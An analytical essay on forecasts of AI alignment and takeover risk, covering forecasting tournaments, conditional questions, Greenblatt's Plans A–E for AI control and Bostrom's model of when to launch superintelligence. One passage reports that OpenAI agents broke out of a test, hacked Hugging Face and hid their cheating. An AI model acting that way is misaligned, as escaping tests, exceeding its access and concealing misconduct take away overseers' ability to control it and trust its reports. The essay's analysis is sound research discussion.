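The survey didn't ask about extinction separately for the later periods. The sceptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 could consist almost entirely of grim futures that humanity survives. If so, they would still disagree with the concerned group about extinction, however long the forecast period.

Some of these outcomes aren't failures of alignment either. A dictator's surveillance system may do exactly what he intends. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent that, and might help him. Deliberate misuse of this kind made up about half of the sceptics' total for the years before 2100, so the thousand-year figures don't measure how likely they thought alignment was to fail.

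The two camps' forecasts of when AI will displace humans were 405 years apart. This gap is the best evidence that dates matter, because the question didn't combine different kinds of disaster. But dates can't easily explain all of the disagreement, since both camps expected powerful AI this century and still disagreed about what it would do. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

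### How the short-range forecasts have held up

Most of the questions run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which camp forecast better overall. One question that seems to have an early answer asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%.

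In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. If the question's judges agree that AI supplied the key pieces, the answer is yes, more than three years early. Both camps had thought this unlikely, but the sceptics' forecast was closer.

Such a proof wouldn't have changed either camp's view of the danger much. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be 20% with a proof and 24% without one, and the sceptics' would be 0.12% with a proof and 0.10% without one. A camp could therefore be right about the mathematics and wrong about catastrophe, or the reverse.

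In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that later occurred.

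All eleven sceptics had taken part in that tournament, while the institute recruited the concerned group separately, so these results are better evidence about the sceptics and people like them than about the concerned group. They are a reason to doubt the sceptics' long timelines. Anyone who felt safe mainly because they expected AI to take centuries to become dangerous has less reason to feel safe, but the results don't affect the argument that people are hard to wipe out.

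They also don't show whether 5% was a good forecast for an alignment solution. AI has advanced faster than either group in the tournament expected, but in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still saw no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations. If AI keeps advancing faster than theory, a solution is less likely to come in time, even if it comes when the forecasters expected.

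## Conditional questions that mix two causes

Both camps gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved by 2030, perhaps for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One of the study's questions had a further problem, because a "yes" was good news to some forecasters and bad news to others.

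### From interviews to questions

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, which the study defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

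Staff at the institute turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the institute used these and other quick ratings to choose eleven. It added two popular questions from forecasting websites and asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of the thirteen. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only a few questions, so four to six experts rated each one.

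Among questions about events by 2030, the superforecasters found those the institute produced with this method about nine times as informative, on average, as popular ones from forecasting websites. Of the 21 experts, 15 named something related to alignment as a warning sign, but the longer survey had no question about whether alignment has a solution.

The results aren't independent of the institute's eight-week debates. All eight superforecasters had taken part in them, and the institute drew the experts from its list of candidates for the same project.

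### "Aligned AGI does not exist"

One interviewee's warning sign was that "Aligned AGI does not exist" by 2070. The institute's staff wrote a question whose answer would be yes unless some AI system met all of these conditions by then:

- **Knowledge:** it scores at least 90% on average in an exam covering 57 subjects, and at least 75% in each subject.
- **Programming:** it solves at least 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt.
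- **Alignment tests:** it does well on tests chosen by a panel of experts.
- **Trust:** the median leading safety researcher is at least 75% confident that it is truly aligned and not pretending, and fewer than a tenth are less than 50% confident.

The two groups reacted to this question in opposite ways:

| Average answers | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 46% |
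| Overall risk of extinction by 2100 | 0.25% | 17% |
| Change in that risk if there is no aligned AGI | 0.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Value of information, as a share of the maximum | 0.4% | 14.7% |

(The 34% and 46% are different kinds of average, so the gap between them is only approximate.)

This question was the most informative one for the experts, but it was not very informative for the superforecasters. It was the only question on which a "yes" lowered the superforecasters' average estimate of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI to mean there would probably be no AGI of any kind.

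As the question is worded, the answer is "yes" if nobody builds a capable system, if nobody aligns one, or if someone builds an aligned AGI but can't convince safety researchers that it is aligned.

Nobody asked the superforecasters how likely they thought AGI was by 2070, so this explanation is a guess. There is some reason to doubt it. The sceptical camp, which had included these superforecasters, gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Passing an exam and a programming test, as the AGI question required, is much easier. Perhaps the superforecasters expected AGI to arrive mostly after 2070, or paid more attention to the word "AGI" than to the conditions.

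Only eight superforecasters and six experts answered this question, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in informativeness between any two individual questions in either group. In samples this small, one person could change a result considerably. On a different question, one superforecaster's quick answers implied a value of information of 1.8% of the maximum, while their longer answers implied 25%.

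The ambiguity doesn't depend on sample size, though, and it affected other questions too. Another interviewee's warning sign was evidence from safety researchers, by some measure, that alignment is difficult. The answer to the written question would have been "yes" if the leaders of alignment organisations put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10%, or if someone proved that a problem central to alignment is computationally intractable. Ana could expect the first condition and Ben the second. Even the proof might show only how long a computer would take to solve the problem, not whether a solution exists. The longer survey didn't include this question.

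### Taking the question apart

Suppose two forecasters, Finn and Greta, both give a 34% chance that there will be no aligned AGI by 2070. For simplicity, assume that "aligned" describes the first AGI and that researchers always judge correctly whether it is aligned.

| | Finn | Greta |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 70% | 95% |
| Chance that it is aligned, if someone builds it | 94% | 70% |
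| Chance of no AGI | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of unaligned AGI | 4% | 29% |
| **Chance of no aligned AGI** | **34%** | **34%** |

If Finn and Greta learned only that there was no aligned AGI in 2070, Finn would conclude that there was probably no AGI, while Greta would conclude that there was probably an unaligned one.

This difference alone could make them react in opposite ways. Suppose they agree that the risk of extinction by 2100 is 1% if nobody builds AGI by 2070, 5% if someone builds an aligned AGI, and 20% if someone builds an unaligned one. A "yes" would lower Finn's overall estimate from 4.4% to 3.3% but raise Greta's from 9.1% to 17%.

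A "yes" can lower someone's estimate only if a "no" would raise it. Finn puts the risk with an aligned AGI at 5%, which is above his overall estimate. The superforecasters who lowered their estimates must likewise have thought that the risk would be above their overall estimate if some AI system met all four conditions. This can make sense, because people could misuse an aligned AGI, or another company could build an unaligned one soon afterwards.

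The original question also ignores that second possibility. A single aligned system is enough for a "no", however many unaligned ones exist alongside it. A better version would ask about AGI and alignment in turn:

1. What is the chance that someone builds AGI by 2070?
2. Suppose someone does. What is the chance that the first AGI is aligned?
3. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 in each of these cases?
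   - Nobody builds AGI by 2070.
   - Someone builds AGI by 2070, and the first one is aligned.
   - Someone builds AGI by 2070, and the first one is not aligned.

There are only three cases because an AGI that doesn't exist can't be aligned. The interviewer can multiply the risk in each case by the chance of that case and add the results to get an overall risk. The interviewer can then show that figure to the respondent as a check.

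The definition of "aligned" must not depend on whether a catastrophe follows. If people called an AGI unaligned only after it caused a catastrophe, question 3 would partly repeat question 2. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* rules out pairs of questions that overlap this way.

A survey also needs a separate question about whether researchers would trust the system to be aligned. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the first AGI will be aligned, that researchers would recognise an aligned system 80% of the time, and that they would mistake an unaligned one for aligned 10% of the time. The chance that researchers will call the system aligned is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. A survey that asked only about the researchers' verdict would make this forecaster look more pessimistic about alignment than they are.

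These questions separate alignment from AI timelines, but not the feasibility of alignment from its timing. Greta's 30% chance that the first AGI will be unaligned could mean that a solution would come too late or that there is none. To find out which, an interviewer would have to ask what people could achieve with unlimited time, as the model questionnaire does.

### What an event causes and what it reveals

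A house that a fire engine visits tonight is much more likely to burn down than one that no engine visits, because the visit is evidence of a fire. But the visit also makes the fire less likely to destroy the house, and only this effect matters to someone deciding whether to call the fire brigade.

Conditional questions about AI can mix these two effects. Among the questions about 2030, both groups found the most informative was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs. If this happened, the experts' average estimate of the risk of extinction would be 1.9 times as high.

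Will Aldred, commenting on the institute's summary of the study, found this surprising. He accepted that such an event would suggest AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but added that it might also alarm politicians and the public into taking the danger seriously, which could lower the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not have expected this kind of harm to provoke a useful response. It added that, mostly for Aldred's reason, the concerned group in its debates would have become less worried after disasters in which AI killed growing numbers of people.

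McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events to cause changes in the risk, and they didn't ask interviewees which events would. This suited their purpose, since a good warning sign only has to reveal danger, as a smoke alarm does. But the same answers can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy.

The distinction can greatly change a forecast about alignment. In one of the two equally likely worlds described earlier, AGI takes 5 years on average and alignment takes 10. In the other, they take 50 and 100. Assuming alignment certainly has a solution, what is the chance that people find it within 20 years if nobody builds AGI in that time?

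If nothing stopped people from building AGI, its absence is strong evidence that this is the slow world. The probability of the slow world rises from 50% to 97%, and the chance of an alignment solution within 20 years is only about 20%. If a treaty prevented AGI instead, and countries signed it for reasons unrelated to the pace of research, the absence of AGI is not evidence about which world this is. The probability of the slow world stays at 50%, and the chance of a solution is 52%.

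Both answers are correct, but only the second shows what a treaty would achieve. An interviewer should therefore explain why the supposed event happens. Where the model questionnaire says "Suppose nobody builds AGI", it could also add that an unrelated agreement prevents it. Otherwise, respondents might imagine a world where all AI research is unusually hard.

An "if" about a person can be just as unclear. Metaculus' *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* (2023) invited forecasts for two cases, one in which Sam Altman became OpenAI's next permanent chief executive and one in which he didn't. It opened in November 2023, just after the board had dismissed him. A forecaster could have considered how Altman would affect alignment research, or what his return would reveal about who had power at the company. (He did return.)

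### A four-year deadline

OpenAI set the goal in that question in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan asked Leike about the deadline, and Leike said the team wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and still useful if AI progressed very fast. The team hoped to know after two years which techniques could align an AI researcher, and to have mostly finished building that researcher after three. It would spend the last year using the AI researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

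Leike also discussed what might happen if the team missed its deadline. AI might not yet be good enough to do the research, in which case superintelligence would probably be further away too and there would be more time. GPT-4 had already proved too weak to be much use. If AI was capable enough but the alignment work had turned out harder than expected, the team might need more time, or its general approach might have been "misguided". He called the problem very tractable and didn't suggest that it might have no solution, though a missed deadline would fit that possibility too.

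Suppose Ana's and Ben's forecasts applied to this goal. Ana would give a 9% chance of success within four years and Ben 12%. Failure would be 91% likely on Ana's view and 88% likely on Ben's, so it would be almost no evidence of which of them was right.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. The team's goal then became harder to interpret, because it could fail for a reason unrelated to how hard alignment is. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, would resolve to "no" if the team broke up before Yudkowsky believed it had succeeded. The question resolved to "no" on 20 May, three years before the deadline. Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* before 2027, had resolved to "no" on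 17 May.

The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* is still open. OpenAI has until 30 June 2027 to declare that it has met the goal or has very high confidence in a solution. In 2026, the question's 218 forecasters put the chance at 1%. A forecaster could give 1% because they think alignment is impossible or will take longer. They could also expect another company to solve it, or think OpenAI has stopped pursuing this goal. McCaslin and colleagues had superforecasters rate ten popular questions from forecasting websites. This one was the most informative, but its value of information was only 0.28% of the maximum.

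Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, combines "later" and "never" in its rules. It concerns what OpenAI will say about superintelligence after 2027, and the answer is yes even if OpenAI says it hasn't solved the problem yet but expects to in a few more years. Traders put the chance at 23%, but that figure can't show how many of them expect a late solution and how many expect none.

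A later deadline leaves the same ambiguity. On *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align*, a similar question about superintelligence with a deadline of 2030, traders put the chance of "yes" at 21%. The figure on Metaculus was 1%, but this question gives OpenAI more time, and very few people had traded on it. The other 79% could reflect doubt that alignment will be solved by 2030 or doubt that it can be solved at all.

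A follow-up question would help much more. The interviewer could ask forecasters to suppose that researchers keep working on alignment, that nothing catastrophic stops them, and that they still have no solution when the deadline passes. Forecasters would then estimate the chance that researchers find one in the following ten years and the chance that they ever do. After four years without a solution, Ana would answer 20% and 95%, and Ben would answer 12% and 15%.

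## What each answer implies for slowing AI down

Ana thinks alignment will take a long time to solve, and Ben thinks it probably has no solution, so a ten-year ban on work towards AGI would be worth more to Ana. How much more depends on what alignment researchers could do during the ban.

### Ten more years

Suppose that the ban starts now and that AGI is 20 years away on average once it ends. If a solution exists, researchers miss the deadline only if they are still looking when the ban ends and AGI then arrives first. If they get through d years' worth of ordinary work during the ban, the chance of a solution in time is:

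p × (1 − exp(−d/m) × m/(a + m))

| Alignment research during the ban | Ana's chance of a solution in time | Ben's chance of a solution in time |
|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 30% | 19% |
| Continues at half speed | 38% | 22% |
| Continues at the usual speed | 44% | 24% |
| Doubles in speed | 55% | 25% |

The first row is the same as having no ban. At the usual speed, the ban adds 14 percentage points for Ana and 5 for Ben, whose chance can never go above 25%.

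Slowing AI down could speed up alignment research if companies moved staff and computing power to it from capabilities. It could also delay that research, because a strict ban might stop the experiments that alignment needs. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, plan to audit a model repeatedly while they build it. If they see signs of misalignment, they will look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they will change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. That explanation could be valuable evidence about whether alignment can be solved, and a ban on training new models might prevent anyone from getting it.

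A looser ban could allow experiments on existing models, but people who want to slow AI down disagree about whether those experiments would be enough to solve alignment. Some would keep developing AI up to the strongest systems they could safely control, because those systems would get more research done each year. Others think any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust.

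### More effort on the same problem

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how the danger varies with political will. He describes five situations:

- **Plan A:** Countries cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety for about ten years, and develop AI slowly.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years of extra time for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI.
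- **Plan D:** A small team inside a company, with little support and limited computing power, tries to get useful research out of AI and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Transformer quotes him as saying that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He also told Transformer that the basic methods for using AI to help supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. More effort might therefore achieve a lot, but he expects many methods to break down once models far exceed human ability.

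If alignment had no solution and unaligned superintelligence always took over, every plan that ended in superintelligence would fail. On those assumptions, Greenblatt's estimates imply at most a 7% chance that alignment has no solution. Ben puts that chance at 75%, so he would have to consider even a perfectly executed Plan A as dangerous as Greenblatt considers Plan E.

Time alone doesn't explain the 68-point difference between Plans A and E. Plan A also includes cooperation and a lot of money, and countries might have agreed to it because the danger had become obvious. A ten-year delay without those things could achieve much less.

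Plan A also needs the most political will, and Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He nevertheless co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### How long a wait is worth

If superintelligence would save lives, delaying it would mean more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases. He counts only the interests of people already alive.

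Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately then gives people more expected years than never launching it, provided that the chance x of it killing everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die in that year and lose a 50% chance of a very long life, a loss of about 1.25 points, so the wait is worth it. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19% and waiting another year would gain about two points and lose about two.

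The best waiting time depends heavily on how fast the risk falls, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
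| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If alignment research is fast, people don't need to wait long. If it is extremely slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The longest waits make sense when the pace is somewhere in between, so as someone becomes more pessimistic about alignment, they may first favor a longer delay and then no delay at all.

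These results also depend on how much people value later years and how much superintelligence would benefit them. If the starting risk is 50% and never falls, caring 3% less about each successive year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, caring less about later years at the same rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 142 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between now and never drops from 97% to 33%.

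Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could be worthwhile in theory if they lowered existential risk and future people counted. Some existing people also reject his conclusion on their own behalf. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

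Bostrom also considers when a delay would do the most good. He expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one version of his model, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. If AGI already exists and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If AGI is five years away but people could build it sooner, the best choice at those risks is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building it immediately and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

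This strategy assumes that people can safely study an AGI before they launch it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, hacked Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If more capable systems do the same, the period when Bostrom expects the fastest progress could also be the most dangerous. Someone who accepts MIRI's argument that people won't get a second try would want the delay to come earlier.

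### If there is no solution

The top row of Bostrom's table describes a world where research never makes AI safer. Delay can't improve the odds there, but it postpones the danger. A halt of several decades would let many people alive today live out their lives and give societies time to strengthen their institutions, as Großmann wants. After that, people would have to make the halt permanent, settle for a weaker definition of success, or accept the risk.

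A lasting ban has to work every year. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, it would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. It could also become harder to enforce, since better chips and algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Bostrom warns that tight global enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative countries.

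Settling for a weaker definition of solved alignment, such as having a trusted AI researcher instead of a total guarantee, works only if people can meet it and if meeting it gives enough protection.

Accepting the risk makes sense to people who think, as many sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates did, that unaligned AI would probably leave most of humanity alive. It can also make sense to someone who expects a catastrophe but shares Bostrom's values. So two people could agree that alignment has no solution, yet one could want a permanent ban and the other could want superintelligence immediately.

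People may also be wrong about whether alignment can be solved. They may decide it is impossible and abandon research that would have succeeded with more time. Or they may keep extending a temporary ban while waiting for a solution that doesn't exist, without preparing for what happens if the ban fails.

### If alignment is on track

For someone who thinks today's methods nearly suffice, delay mostly postpones the benefits. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately unless research removes almost all of the remaining risk each year.

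Adrià Garriga-Alonso is optimistic because he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Transformer reports that he doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because new models require so much capital and progress has been so smooth. If he is right, a pause would also deprive developers of some of the practice that is making AI safer.

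The main objection is that developers have gained this practice on systems they can still supervise, so it may not prepare them for AI they can't supervise. The remaining risk may also be too high even if alignment is going well. Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction, the low end of David Dalrymple's range, could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces.

Stuart Russell doubts that companies will make AI safe enough without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Someone who agrees with him could want a pause to give governments time to write the rules, even if researchers already knew how to meet them.

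### What would end the halt

Many proposals to slow AI down include a condition for ending the restriction. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, MIRI calls for AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". If Großmann is right that researchers can't solve alignment once and for all, MIRI's condition might never be met.

MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, so it doesn't believe the ban it is asking for will last forever. Bostrom makes a similar point about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date but seem to want superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help.

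If research continued at its usual speed under MIRI's halt, Ana and Ben would both give the halt an 80% chance of lasting ten years. Ana would give it a 14% chance of lasting a century, and Ben 75%. They could campaign for the same halt while expecting it to last for very different lengths of time.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to lift the ban if the public still opposed superintelligence. The ban could also end too soon if scientists wrongly agreed that a method was safe.

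In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a US bill that would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no condition for ending the ban, so even an alignment solution that convinced every expert wouldn't end it unless Congress changed the law. The pause would end once a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, which could happen even if alignment remained unsolved.

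The bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition could cover the human-level AI researcher that Jan Leike wants to build. Someone who supported the bill to gain time for Leike's plan might be supporting a permanent ban on building that researcher, the plan's most important step.

According to Axios, Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. The attack is good evidence against present methods, so it is a reason to pause until there are better ones. A permanent ban needs a further argument, for example, that no method will ever be good enough, or that people shouldn't build superintelligence even if they can do it safely.

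Sanders had already proposed a different kind of stopping rule. His March 2026 bill in the U.S. Senate would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

| Measure | What would end it | What happens if alignment has no solution |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | A solution to alignment | It never ends |
| 2025 statement's ban | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | It never ends, unless scientists mistakenly agree that superintelligence is safe |
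| 2026 bill's ban on superintelligence | No condition listed | It stays until Congress changes the law |
| 2026 bill's pause on advanced AI | A regulator with rules and a review process | It can end anyway |
| Moratorium on data centres | A law to protect the public | It can end anyway |

Bostrom prefers a pause that ends by itself. A leading company could stop to work on safety, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, until a competitor caught up. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, but current leads are only a few months, so it would hardly help Ana. An international ban could give her decades, though Bostrom thinks it is also more likely to become permanent.

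An interviewer can find out what supporters of a measure to slow AI are committing themselves to by asking whether they would still want it if they learned that alignment had no solution, and whether they would want it if researchers were five years from finding one. Someone who would want it only in the first case may see it as a permanent ban that protects against an unsolvable problem, while someone who would want it only in the second probably wants to give researchers time to find a solution.

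A halt could also include a review date. Ana and Ben might both vote for ten years. If nobody had solved alignment by then, Ana would have reason to ask for more time. Ben would be almost sure that there was no solution, and would have to decide what to do without one.
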